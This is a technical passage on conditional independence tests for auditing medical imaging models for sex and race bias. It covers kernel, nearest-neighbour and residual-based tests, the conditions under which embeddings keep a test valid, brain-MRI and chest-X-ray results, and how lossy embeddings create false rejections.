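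Unlike GCM, PCM never predicts the embedding from *C*, so a longer embedding does not require more regressions. PCM is also more sensitive than checking, on separate groups of patients, whether adding the embedding reduces the prediction error. Lundborg and colleagues show that in linear models PCM can detect an improvement of the order of $1/n$, whereas that check can only detect one of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 patients, $1/n$ is 0.0001 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01.

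PCM tests whether the embedding changes the *average* of the attribute once *C* is known. For an attribute with two values, this is the same as testing conditional independence, because the average determines the whole distribution. With four race groups, the auditor can test each group against the rest and correct for running four tests. Age is harder to test, because an embedding might reveal that a patient is either very young or very old without changing the patient's expected age, and PCM would have no power to detect this.

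### Kernel tests

Kernel tests compare pairs of patients. The question is whether patients with unusually similar embeddings, given their hospital, view and age, also tend to share the attribute. The usual measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(e, e') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e - e' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets the scale. Two identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, two embeddings at a distance of σ have 0.61, and two at a distance of 3σ have 0.01.

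The standard version is the kernel conditional independence test (KCI) of Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of patients three times, once from the embedding and *C* together, once from *A* and once from *C*. This gives three tables, $K_{EC}$, $K_A$ and $K_C$, each with a row and a column for every patient. Centre each table so that its rows and columns average zero.
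2. Remove from the first two tables what a smooth function of *C* can predict. With λ as a small constant and *I* as the identity matrix, this means multiplying on both sides by $Q = \lambda(K_C + \lambda I)^{-1}$:

$$K_{E \mid C} = Q K_{EC} Q, \qquad K_{A \mid C} = Q K_A Q$$

3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results:

$$T = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i,j} K_{E \mid C}(i,j)\, K_{A \mid C}(i,j)$$

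4. Compare *T* with its distribution under the null hypothesis, which is a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The auditor can simulate this sum or approximate it with a gamma distribution.

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, KCI can in principle detect any form of dependence, including the one that GCM misses. In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar case, where one variable depended on the square of some noise. With 100 test observations, GCM almost never rejected the false hypothesis of conditional independence, while KCI usually did. But KCI also rejected the hypothesis too often when it was true in the same set-up, so part of its apparent power came from regression error.

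Zhang and colleagues warn that if λ or the scale of the kernel for *C* is too large, the regression removes too little of the effect of *C* and the test rejects true null hypotheses. If they are too small, it removes too much and the test misses real dependence. In their simulations with 200 and 400 observations and one to five conditioning variables, the Type I error rate stayed close to the chosen level. Power fell as they added conditioning variables but rose quickly with sample size. When all the relationships were linear and the noise was normal, partial correlation missed far fewer dependences than KCI, because KCI tests for dependence of any form.

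The gamma approximation produced slightly too many false rejections in those simulations, and Pogodin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that its p-values were wrong. They replace it with a wild bootstrap, which gives each patient a random plus or minus sign, multiplies every pair's contribution to *T* by both patients' signs, and repeats this many times to estimate how large *T* becomes by chance.

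KCI also becomes expensive in large samples. With 10,000 patients, each table has 100 million entries. Strobl, Zhang and Visweswaran (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, proposed two faster versions, the randomized conditional independence test (RCIT) and the randomized conditional correlation test (RCoT). Both replace the tables with a few random waves, called Fourier features:

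$$\phi(e) = \sqrt{2}\cos(w^{\top}e + b)$$

Here *w* is a random direction, drawn from a normal distribution, and *b* is a random shift. By default RCoT uses 5 such waves for the embedding, 5 for the attribute and 100 for *C*. It regresses each of the ten embedding and attribute waves on the 100 waves for *C*, calculates the 25 covariances between the embedding's residuals and the attribute's, and multiplies the sum of their squares by *n*. RCoT therefore resembles a GCM that first applies random nonlinear functions to the data. In the example with the values −1, 0 and 1, a wave such as cos(*e*) has the same value at −1 and 1 and a higher value at 0, so it is correlated with sex.

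Five waves may be too few to summarise hundreds of numbers, and Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (discussed below) recommend more for the embedding. RCoT can also miss some dependence because it measures the similarity of embeddings without including *C*. Suppose an embedding number tends to be high for women at one hospital and low for women at another of the same size. The two covariances cancel, so RCoT and GCM both miss the dependence, as an average gap in scores would. KCI and PCM can find it. An auditor who prefers RCoT or GCM can run it separately in each hospital.

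Discrete attributes such as sex and race can be difficult to test with existing software. Zhang and colleagues developed KCI for continuous variables, and *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the RCIT implementation in the causal-learn package does not directly support discrete variables. Turning each group into a column of zeros and ones lets the test run, but the auditor should check its Type I error rate by simulation.

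### Nearest-neighbour tests

Nearest-neighbour tests estimate the conditional mutual information $I(E; A \mid C)$, the measure that Data AUDIT used for detectability. It is zero exactly when *E* is independent of *A* given *C*. The estimate does not require a model of how the variables are related, only counts of similar patients. The main version, CMIknn, comes from Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*. For each patient *i*:

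1. Find the distance to the *k*th most similar patient on *E*, *A* and *C* together. The distance between two patients is the largest difference between them on any single number.
2. Count the patients within that distance on *C* alone ($k^{C}_i$), on *E* and *C* ($k^{EC}_i$), and on *A* and *C* ($k^{AC}_i$).

The estimate is then

$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[ \psi(k^{C}_i) - \psi(k^{EC}_i) - \psi(k^{AC}_i) \right]$$

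where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Suppose *k* is 20, and for one patient the three counts are 200, 40 and 50. Of the 200 patients who are similar on *C*, a fifth also have a similar embedding and a quarter have a similar attribute. If the two were unrelated, about 10 patients would be similar on everything (200 × 1/5 × 1/4). There are 20, so this patient contributes about

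$$\ln\frac{20 \times 200}{40 \times 50} = \ln 2 = 0.69$$

With 10 patients instead of 20, the contribution would be about zero.

To get a p-value, the auditor gives each patient the attribute of another patient with a similar *C*, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. Auditors usually swap among the 5 to 10 nearest neighbours. A larger neighbourhood increases power, but also the risk of false rejections, because the patients who swap are less alike. For the estimate, a rule of thumb is to set *k* to 10% or 20% of the sample size. Runge explains that a larger *k* makes the estimate more stable because random fluctuations average out.

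*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, says that these tests make very weak assumptions but need far more computation than correlation-based tests. It also lists estimators for mixtures of continuous and discrete variables, which suit an audit of sex or race. *Nearest-Neighbor Sampling Based Conditional Independence Testing* (2023) describes a variant that copies the value of the single nearest neighbour and replaces the counts with classifiers. The variant trains two neural networks for every resampled dataset, so it is unlikely to be faster.

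Long embeddings may also be a problem, because when the distance between two patients is the largest of several hundred differences, even nearest neighbours can be far apart. Nearly every patient may then fall within that same distance on age or hospital, which makes the counts uninformative.

### Which embeddings keep the test valid

Sometimes the auditor wants to know about the image itself and uses the embedding only to make the test feasible. In *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply an existing conditional independence test to the embedding instead of the image, and prove when this works.

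An encoder fixed in advance causes no difficulty, since the embedding is then a function of the image alone. But an encoder's parameters come from data, possibly from the same patients. Let $\hat\beta$ be those parameters, and let a superscript *n* mean the values for all patients in the test. The theorem requires that

$$\hat\beta \perp A^n \mid (X, C)^n$$

The encoder's parameters must contain no information about the patients' attributes beyond what the images and confounders provide. If this holds and the images are independent of the attributes given the confounders ($X \perp A \mid C$), then the embeddings are too ($E \perp A \mid C$). Any test that controls Type I error for the embeddings therefore also controls it for the images.

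| How the encoder was trained | Condition met? |
|---|---|
| On other patients, with any labels | Yes |
| On the tested patients' images alone | Yes |
| On the tested patients' images and *C* | Yes |
| To predict *A* in the tested patients | Not in general |
| On the tested patients' diagnoses or reports | Not in general |

The test fails most clearly when the encoder has been trained to predict the attribute in the same patients used for the test. Suppose someone replaces the images of 500 patients with random noise and trains a large network to predict each patient's sex. The network can memorise the answers, and its embedding then reveals the patients' sex almost perfectly. A sensitive test would reject the null hypothesis even though the noise contains no information about sex.

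The last row of the table follows from the theorem's condition and is easier to overlook. Radiology reports often mention a patient's sex or age, and diagnoses can depend on the attribute in ways the image doesn't show, such as when doctors underdiagnose one group. An encoder that has memorised such text or labels can leak the attribute. Testing on patients whose data wasn't used in training removes the problem, whatever the encoder learned from.

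Under the theorem, a rejection shows that the image contains information about the attribute beyond *C*, but a failure to reject does not show that the image lacks it, because the encoder may have discarded it. This matters less when auditing a particular model, because information the encoder discards cannot affect the score.

### Simulations on UK Biobank brain scans

Simnacher and colleagues then tested the approach on brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They sampled real scans along with the same people's confounders, including age, sex, head size and assessment site, and generated an artificial variable to test against the scans. Under the null hypothesis, this variable depended only on the confounders and random noise. Under the alternative, it also depended on 139 brain volumes that the software FastSurfer had measured from the scan.

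They varied the sample size from 145 to 10,000 people, the number of confounders from 1 to 15, and whether the confounders' effects were linear or curved. They used four embeddings: the 139 volumes, a noisy copy of them, 165 related measurements from the software FreeSurfer, and 256 numbers from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images) trained on a different set of brain scans. They repeated each setting 200 times, so an observed Type I error rate between about 2% and 8% is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

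| Test | Rejected true hypotheses too often | Power | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCoT | Up to 1,100 people; slightly at 1,964 and 5,000 with more than two confounders | Among the highest | None at these sizes |
| CMIknn | No | Close to RCoT with FreeSurfer; almost none with the autoencoder | About 37 minutes per test at 1,100 people |
| Conditional permutation test with a kernel statistic | At some medium sizes | Good with one confounder, almost none with several | Slow in large samples |
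| FCIT, which compares prediction errors | No, it hardly ever rejected | Low | Sometimes failed to run at up to 460 people |
| Wald test in a linear model | Above 1,475 people, if confounding was curved | Among the highest | Needs more people than embedding numbers and confounders combined |

RCoT is unreliable in small samples because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only in large ones. It also gets worse with more confounders, though Simnacher and colleagues think that increasing the number of waves for *C* along with the number of confounders might help. The Wald test removes only the linear part of the confounding, so more data make a false rejection more likely, as with age bands. This is a concern for published research because studies of brain scans often use the Wald test.

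The choice of embedding hardly affected Type I error, as the theorem suggests, but it greatly affected power. With the autoencoder, whose embeddings were less closely related to the 139 volumes, CMIknn rejected false null hypotheses about as rarely as true ones. RCoT and the Wald test also lost some power, but at the largest sample sizes they still detected the dependence almost every time.

RCoT was consistently fast, but the run times of CMIknn and the conditional permutation test grew with the square of the sample size. The researchers ran CMIknn on at most 1,100 people. At that rate of growth, one CMIknn test on 10,000 people would take about two days.

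In every simulation with a real dependence, the artificial variable was a weighted sum of the brain volumes, which is the kind of relationship a linear test detects most easily. The simulations therefore don't show how much power any of the tests would have to detect a U-shaped dependence like the one GCM misses. The artificial variable was also continuous, so it resembled age more than sex or race.

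### Personality traits and leftover confounding

Simnacher and colleagues applied their tests to two real questions. The first was whether brain structure is related to personality in healthy people, on which earlier studies disagreed. They had 107 brain measurements and six trait scores, such as neuroticism and sociability, for 8,634 participants. The largest earlier replication study had 1,107 participants. None of the 642 Wald tests was significant at the 0.05 level after correction for multiple testing. RCoT, applied to all the brain measurements at once, found no significant relationship either, and its p-values were generally larger than those of the Wald tests. The researchers suggest that nonlinear confounding may have made the Wald p-values smaller.

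They fairly conclude that there is no evidence of a link. Because the study had thousands of participants, its null result is more informative than the earlier ones. But it did not test for equivalence, so small effects remain possible.

The second question was whether a common way of removing confounders from brain data works. Researchers often "regress out" a confounder by predicting each brain measurement from it in a linear model and keeping the residuals. For each confounder in turn, Simnacher and colleagues did this and then used RCoT to test whether the residuals still depended on it, given all the others:

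| Confounder regressed out | p-value |
|---|---|
| Sex | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Head size | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Assessment date | 0.008 |
| Head position | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.07 |
| Assessment site | 0.23 |
| Genetic ancestry | 0.25 |

An auditor could use this design to check a developer's claim to have removed sex from an embedding. Simnacher and colleagues read the results as a sign that regression leaves strong effects of sex and head size behind, probably curved effects and interactions. But the correction itself may have created some of the dependence, since sex and head size are related and have the two smallest p-values. For example, if a brain measurement depends only on head size, and men's heads are larger on average, regressing out sex subtracts more from the men's values than from the women's. A man and a woman with the same head size had the same expected measurement before the correction, but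 now the man's is lower. The residuals therefore depend on sex given head size, although the original measurements did not. An auditor should also run the same conditional test on the original embedding.

### Choosing a test

If *C* defines only a few strata, such as combinations of hospital and view, the auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by shuffling the attribute within each stratum, as when testing a score. This is valid with any test statistic, including the AUROC of a probe if the auditor retrains the probe after every shuffle. The tests in this section are mainly useful when *C* includes continuous variables such as age, or so many categories that the strata become too small.

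For those cases, the brain scan simulations support the following choices:

| Patients | Confounders | Test | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,100 | 1–15 | CMIknn | May have almost no power if the embedding captures the relevant features poorly |
| About 1,100–5,000 | 1 or 2 | RCoT | |
| About 1,100–5,000 | 4–15 | RCoT | Rejects slightly too often, so a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence |
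| 10,000 | 1–15 | RCoT | |

Simnacher and colleagues suggest that other tests may work better than RCoT when there are more than twenty confounders. They do not recommend the Wald test for general use because auditors seldom know that all the confounding is linear.

The simulations did not include GCM or PCM, so the results don't show how either compares with RCoT or how many patients each needs. In theory, PCM suits a long embedding and a binary attribute. GCM is simpler and uses all the patients at once, but it can detect dependence only when it appears as a correlation.

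An auditor can use the design of the simulations to check the chosen test on the data at hand. The auditor fits a model that predicts sex from hospital, view and age, and uses its probabilities to draw an artificial sex for every patient. The artificial values are independent of the embedding given *C* by construction, so a sound test at the 5% level should reject in about 5% of 200 such draws. If it rejects in 15%, a small p-value for the patients' real sex is weak evidence of conditional dependence.

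## When the image itself is conditioned on

So far the auditor has held measurements such as hospital, view and age fixed. A test that also holds the image fixed cannot detect unfairness in a model that takes only the image as input. Such a test checks whether the model scores women and men differently when their X-rays are the same, and its null hypothesis is true of every image-only model.

Suppose a developer builds a classifier that estimates the patient's sex from the X-ray and adds 0.2 to the score of anyone who appears to be a woman. The classifier is plainly biased. But its score is still a function of the image, so two patients with identical X-rays get identical scores whatever their sex. Anyone who knows the image can work out the score, and the patient's recorded sex adds nothing:

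$$S = f(X) \;\Rightarrow\; S \perp A \mid X$$

The same goes for the decision *D* and the embedding *E*.

The one exception is that a model's output can contain information about a case beyond the input if that case was in the training data. In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) describe this for models that summarise texts. They illustrate it with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the most similar training cases. They tested whether its predictions were independent of the true outcomes given the inputs. On new cases, the test rejected independence at about the expected 5% rate. On training cases, each prediction contained a share of the case's own outcome, which the test could detect. An imaging classifier that has memorised its training patients' labels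 could leak information in the same way, but auditing it on patients outside its training data rules this out.

In practice the auditor has to condition on an embedding instead of the raw image, and a test of the score can then reject, but only for reasons unrelated to fairness. An embedding from another encoder may omit some detail that affects the score and differs between the sexes. If the embedding is the model's own, the score is an exact function of it, so any rejection not due to chance means the regression failed to reproduce that function.

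### Testing labels instead of scores

Labels, by contrast, come from a radiologist's report and not from the image alone, so the hypothesis $Y \perp A \mid X$ can be false. Testing it can reveal something about the data, but not about any model's use of *A*.

Kook and Lundborg tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The label was pleural effusion, and the attribute was race, recorded as White, Black or Asian. They conditioned on age, sex and a pretrained encoder's embedding of the X-ray, which they had cut to 111 components. They also ran the test the other way round, to check whether the X-ray helps to predict effusion once race, age and sex are known. The p-values were:

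| Null hypothesis | GCM | PCM |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion is independent of race, given image, age and sex | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |
| Effusion is independent of the image, given race, age and sex | below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ |

Both tests reject both hypotheses, but the association with race is very weak. The correlations between the residuals of effusion and race were all below 0.015, so race accounts for at most about 0.02% of the variation in effusion that the other variables leave unexplained. Kook and Lundborg remark that rejections are hardly surprising in such a large sample.

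They then repeated the tests on 75 separate random subsamples of 150, 600 and 2,400 records. Only the PCM rejected independence from race at these sizes. The GCM did not because a correlation of 0.015 gives a *T* of only about 0.7 with 2,400 records, compared with 6.4 for the full sample. They infer that the average product of residuals is close to zero while effusion still depends on race in a nonlinear way. With three race groups, this means the association must change direction. For instance, Black patients might be more likely than White patients to have a recorded effusion on some kinds of X-ray and less likely on others.

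The paper describes its 181,342 records as patients, but MIMIC-CXR covers only about 65,000 patients, so the records are almost certainly images, with several from many of the patients. In the worst case, where each patient contributed four images that together carried no more information than one, the corrected p-value would be about 0.03 for the GCM and still below 10⁻²⁰ for the PCM.

### Information in the thirtieth decimal place

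An auditor who conditions on hospital can compare patients from the same hospital, but no two patients share an X-ray. An auditor who conditions on the image therefore has to assume that patients with similar images also have similar chances of a given diagnosis or race. Shah and Peters proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) restates their theorem as follows. If a test keeps its Type I error at 5% or less for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, it has at most 5% power against every continuous distribution in which conditional independence fails. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than rejecting at random 5% of the time without looking at the data.

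Their example shows why. Draw a number *W* from a normal distribution and let *H* be its thirtieth decimal digit. Then create two variables by adding separate random noise to that digit:

$$U = H + \text{noise}_1, \qquad V = H + \text{noise}_2$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, *U* and *V* have a correlation of 0.89. But they are independent given *W*, because *W* fixes the digit and only the separate noise remains. No practical regression on *W* would detect this. *W* would look irrelevant, and the data would look just like data in which *U* and *V* depend on each other and *W* is unrelated to both. A test that correctly rejects conditional independence in that case will wrongly reject it here. Shah and Peters showed that for every conditionally dependent case, there is a conditionally independent one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

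X-rays contain information where people would not look for it. For example, Gichoya and colleagues found traces of race in heavily filtered images. A regression on an embedding may miss such information entirely.

The theorem does not apply when the conditioning variable takes only a few values, so shuffling within hospitals is safe. He and colleagues also show that, for kernel tests, the difficulty comes entirely from the regressions. If the auditor knew the true average of each kernel-transformed variable for every value of *W*, a test could keep its Type I error below 5% at any sample size and still detect any dependence, given enough data.

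### Errors that two regressions share

The theorem is about worst cases, and He and colleagues doubt that it explains why conditional independence tests so often fail in ordinary use. They trace those failures to errors in the two regressions. If a regression is wrong, its error becomes part of the residual. When the hypothesis is true, the average product of the two residuals equals the average product of the two errors:

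$$\text{average}(R) = \text{average}(\text{error}_Y \times \text{error}_A)$$

This is zero if the errors are unrelated, but they are likely to be related because regression methods smooth their predictions and so tend to go wrong on the same images.

Suppose the chance of effusion and the chance that a patient is White both rise sharply with some feature of the image, and both regressions smooth the rise away. For half of the images, both predictions are 5 percentage points too low. For the other half, both are 5 points too high. The product of the errors is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for every image. If the products of the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.15, the GCM statistic will be around

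$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n} \times 0.0025}{0.15}$$

That comes to 1.7 with 10,000 images and 7.1 with 181,342. Two modest errors that are harmless in a small audit would produce an overwhelming rejection in a sample as large as the MIMIC sample.

In the GCM, errors can cancel if they agree in sign for some images and disagree for others. KCI gives much less protection against these errors because it measures dependence separately in different regions of the conditioning variable, so errors that cancel overall can still affect the result.

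In simulations by He and colleagues with a conditioning variable of several dimensions, a test at the 0.05 level rejected true null hypotheses 21% of the time when the dependence it was designed to detect involved the same dimensions as the regressions. The rate was 10% when the dimensions were separate. The test missed no real dependences with shared dimensions and 8% of them with separate dimensions.

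In a simpler simulation, they varied the amount of data available for the regressions but always tested on 200 observations. The Type I error rate stayed under control with 1,000 training observations, but with only 200 training observations it rose sharply for some settings of the kernel on the conditioning variable. An auditor who tunes this kernel to maximize the test's power will tend to pick those settings, because the regression errors look like a signal.

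Splitting the sample does not solve the problem, because a curve that is too smooth will be too smooth for new patients as well. It is still worth doing, since a regression that has memorised the tested patients causes other errors. Fitting the two regressions on different patients does not help much either, because both will still smooth away the same sharp features. If the regressions stay fixed while the number of tested patients grows, the chance of a false rejection in a kernel test approaches 100%.

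Making the regressions more accurate as the sample grows helps. For the GCM, the product of the two mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/*n*, so one very accurate regression can make up for a mediocre one.

### What the embedding discards

Even if the regressions on the embedding are perfect, the test can still falsely reject because the encoder discarded information in the image. In the brain scan tests, the scan was one of the two variables under test, so a poor embedding only reduced power. When the auditor conditions on the image instead, two variables can be independent given the image but dependent given a poor embedding of it.

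Simnacher and colleagues prove that this does not happen if the embedding is sufficient, meaning that at least one of these statements is true:

$$Y \perp X \mid E \quad \text{or} \quad A \perp X \mid E$$

The embedding must keep either all the image's information about the label or all its information about the attribute, and the encoder must not have memorised the tested patients. The embedding does not need to keep both kinds of information. Suppose it keeps all the signs of effusion but loses many traces of race. If race adds nothing about effusion once the image is known, the lost traces cannot improve the prediction of effusion, because the embedding already contains everything in the image that helps predict it.

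For the PCM, it is enough that the best prediction of the label from the embedding equals the best prediction from the image. Simnacher and colleagues acknowledge that even this is implausible for a real encoder. The loss from using the embedding has to be small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an embedding that is good enough for 1,000 patients may not be good enough for 100,000.

Their simulations used speeches from the German parliament and summaries of them by a language model. They generated an artificial yes-or-no outcome from one encoder's embedding of each speech, so the summary could add no information about the outcome beyond that embedding. Then they ran the PCM while conditioning on the embeddings of three other encoders. It rejected the true hypothesis 6% of the time with 1,000 speeches, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding a fourth embedding, from a network trained to predict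 the outcome, lowered the 86% to 38%. When they included the encoder that had generated the outcome, the rate was at most 12%. (Each figure comes from only 50 repetitions.) The error rate also depended on which encoder generated the outcome. When they used a different one and left it out of the conditioning, the rate never went much above 13%.

They also tested whether real summaries reveal the speaker's gender beyond what the speech does. As with a score computed from an X-ray, they should not, unless the language model had memorised the speeches or their speakers. With four general-purpose embeddings of the speech, the PCM gave a *T* of 24.7 for one language model's summaries. When the researchers added embeddings from networks trained to predict gender, *T* fell to 4.2, so at least part of the original result came from information about gender that the general-purpose embeddings had missed.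 The lower value is still significant. The researchers lean towards memorisation as the explanation, but they cannot rule out that the embeddings still miss some information about gender.

### How large a false correlation the loss can create

Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, derive a formula for the size of the problem. It applies to tests like the GCM, which correlate residuals. Let $\hat{Y}_X$ be the best possible prediction of the label from the image and $\hat{Y}_E$ the best possible prediction from the embedding. The difference between them is the part of the prediction that the embedding discards:

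$$\Delta_Y = \hat{Y}_X - \hat{Y}_E$$

Define $\Delta_A$ in the same way for the attribute. If the null hypothesis is true for the image, the residuals that remain after conditioning on the embedding have a correlation of size

$$\rho = |\lambda| \sqrt{R^2_Y \, R^2_A}$$

Here λ is the correlation between $\Delta_Y$ and $\Delta_A$. The partial R² of the label, $R^2_Y$, is the share of the embedding's remaining prediction error that the full image would remove:

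$$R^2_Y = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error from the image}}{\text{mean squared error from the embedding}}$$

and $R^2_A$ is the same for the attribute.

Each residual given the embedding is the residual given the image plus the discarded part. Under the null hypothesis, the two residuals given the image are uncorrelated with each other, and neither is correlated with anything computed from the image. The only covariance left is therefore between the two discarded parts. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the residuals gives the formula.

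So the false correlation disappears if the embedding keeps everything useful for predicting the label, or everything useful for predicting the attribute. It also disappears if what the embedding discards about one is unrelated to what it discards about the other. For example, an encoder could lose both a thin line of fluid that indicates effusion and a detail of the collarbone that indicates race without creating a false correlation, if the two are unrelated. But losing traces of a portable scanner could create one if those traces help predict both race and effusion.

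An auditor cannot measure λ directly, but it is never larger than 1 in size. Thams and Lundborg therefore suggest declaring a tolerance *B* in advance, an upper limit on $\sqrt{R^2_Y R^2_A}$, and rejecting only if the observed correlation is too large for a bias of that size to explain. With $\hat\rho$ as the size of the observed correlation and *se* as its standard error, the p-value is

$$p_B = 2 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\rho - B}{se}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\rho + B}{se}\right)$$

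where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In their example, the analyst assumes that predictions from the embedding have a mean squared error at most 10% larger than predictions from the original, for both variables. Each partial R² is then at most 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091, and so is *B*. The observed correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02. An ordinary test compares 0.12 with zero, a difference of 6 standard errors, and rejects with a p-value below 10⁻⁸. With a tolerance of 0.091, the difference is (0.12 − 0.091)/0.02 = 1.45 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.07. The result would be significant at the 0.05 level only for a tolerance below 0.087.

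### Experiments on text

Thams and Lundborg's only real data were text, so we don't yet know how badly image encoders behave. Their results followed the formula in simulated numerical data and in 15,521 newsgroup posts with artificial outcomes. The ordinary test had about the intended false rejection rate when the discarded parts were unrelated, but when they were fully correlated, the rate rose to 100% as the sample grew, even though $\sqrt{R^2_Y R^2_A}$ was only about 0.1. The test with a tolerance worked if the tolerance was correct, but rejected too often if it was half the correct size.

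A more realistic experiment used 3,000 of the posts. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote a reader's comment on each post and, in a separate call, summarized the post. The comment and the summary are therefore independent given the post. Their measured sentiments had a correlation of 0.52, which conditioning on the post should reduce to zero. Conditioning on an embedding of the post reduced it only to 0.22 with one encoder and 0.23 with another.

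They also tried conditioning on the language model's internal representation of the post, in versions of up to 768 numbers, and the remaining correlation was about the same size. Averaging the representation over the words of the post may have lost information, or 3,000 posts may have been too few for accurate regressions.

Because they could generate 20 more comments and summaries for every post, they could calculate the true values in the formula. The discarded parts had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.72. The choice of tolerance made all the difference to the number of false rejections:

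| Tolerance | False rejections at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|
| None | Far too many with every embedding |
| Half of $\sqrt{R^2_Y R^2_A}$ | Almost as many as with no tolerance |
| The true bias, $\lvert\lambda\rvert\sqrt{R^2_Y R^2_A}$ | About 5% |
| All of $\sqrt{R^2_Y R^2_A}$ | None |

The last choice is safe, but with it the test detected only the strongest real dependences. The third choice worked well and had almost as much power as a test that conditioned on the post itself, but it requires knowing λ.

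The final experiment used 49,050 Reddit replies to 18,743 comments to test whether a reply's politeness or length is related to its success once the comment it answers is fixed. Many comments had several replies, so the researchers could compare replies to the same comment without using embeddings. Conditioning on an embedding of the comment hardly changed the unadjusted correlations, so the embedding removed little of the comment's influence. An auditor has no equivalent check for race because, although several radiologists can read the same X-ray, it belongs to one patient, whose recorded race does not vary.

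### What the MIMIC result can support

Neither paper applies the formula to the MIMIC test, but the calculation is simple. Suppose that race really adds nothing about effusion once the image, age and sex are known. The question is how much the 111 components would have to lose to create a correlation of 0.015, the upper limit that Kook and Lundborg report. If the loss is equally large for race and effusion, each partial R² must be 0.015/|λ|:

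| Correlation between the discarded parts, λ | Partial R² needed | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.021 | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 18% |

If the losses are fully correlated, it would be enough for the predictions of race and effusion to be 1.5% worse than the image allows. If the correlation is 0.7, roughly the value in the experiment with generated text, they would have to be 2.2% worse. Losses of this size are plausible even though the 111 components keep 98% of the embedding's variance, because variance measures how much the numbers differ between images, not how well they predict race or disease.

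The loss for race may well be much larger than that for effusion. Networks trained on whole chest X-rays recognised race with an AUROC of at least 0.97, while linear probes on three encoders' embeddings reached only 0.68 to 0.78. A substantial loss would not be surprising, although these figures come from different studies and a linear probe misses some of what an embedding contains. If the partial R² for race were 0.3 and the losses were fully correlated, a partial R² of 0.00075 for effusion would produce the correlation of 0.015. This partial R² corresponds to an increase in mean squared error of less than 0.1%.

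The PCM's p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ looks much harder to explain away, but an imperfect embedding might still account for it. The p-value corresponds to a *T* of about 18.7 on half of the sample, or a correlation of roughly 0.06 between the residuals of effusion and those of the function that the PCM learned from race, age, sex and the embedding. By the same formula, with fully correlated losses, predictions about 7% worse than the image allows, for both effusion and the learned function, would produce this result. That shortfall is larger than the earlier 1.5%, but not large enough to rule out for an embedding that has been compressed twice. Errors in the random forests used for the regressions could also account for some of the correlation.

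If the dependence is real, it could have several causes. Radiologists or the labelling software may have recorded effusions differently for patients of different races with the same findings, which would bias the labels. Radiologists may also have used information that the image does not show, such as the patient's history or a side view that revealed fluid invisible from the front. When an image is ambiguous, differences between racial groups in how common effusion is can make race informative even if every label is correct.

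The result is good evidence that race adds a little information about recorded effusions beyond these 111 numbers, age and sex, but only weak evidence that race adds anything beyond the X-ray. It provides no evidence about whether a diagnostic model uses race.

### More dimensions, better and worse

One remedy for a lossy embedding is to keep more of its dimensions or combine several encoders. In the parliament simulations, adding embeddings reduced false rejections from 86% to 38%. But each added dimension makes the regressions harder to fit. When the artificial outcome was continuous, the PCM rejected too often with 1,000 speeches, even if the conditioning set included the encoder that had generated the outcome. This problem disappeared with 10,000 speeches.

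Extra dimensions also reduce power. In one set of simulations with 1,000 speeches and a real dependence, the PCM always detected the dependence when Simnacher and colleagues supplied only the right embeddings. When they added other embeddings, or used others instead, it detected the dependence at most about 10% of the time.

Training the regressions on more patients usually reduces their error, but it does not recover the information lost by the encoder, so false rejections become more likely as the sample grows. Real dependence also becomes easier to detect in a larger sample, so an auditor cannot identify a false rejection from a falling p-value.

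Adding a few well-chosen numbers to the conditioning set is more efficient than adding several hundred general-purpose ones. An auditor can train one network on other patients' raw images to predict effusion and another to predict race, then condition on both predictions as well. If either network captures everything in the image that helps predict its variable, the bias disappears for a test like the GCM. The predictions also help measure how much information the original embedding lost. For each variable, they remove some share of the embedding's remaining error. Thams and Lundborg prove that these shares, combined as in the formula, give a lower limit for any valid tolerance. If the result is no longer significant at that tolerance, the known loss is enough to explain it. If the result stays significant, undetected loss could still explain it. In their experiments, richer embeddings revealed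 almost none of the actual loss, so a small measured loss does not show that the actual loss is small.

Before running the real test, an auditor can adapt the design of the parliament simulations:

1. Take the real images and embed them with two encoders.
2. Generate an artificial diagnosis from the embedding of one encoder, with some random noise.
3. Test whether the artificial diagnosis depends on the patients' recorded race, conditioning only on the other encoder's embedding.
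4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, at the sample size of the real audit.

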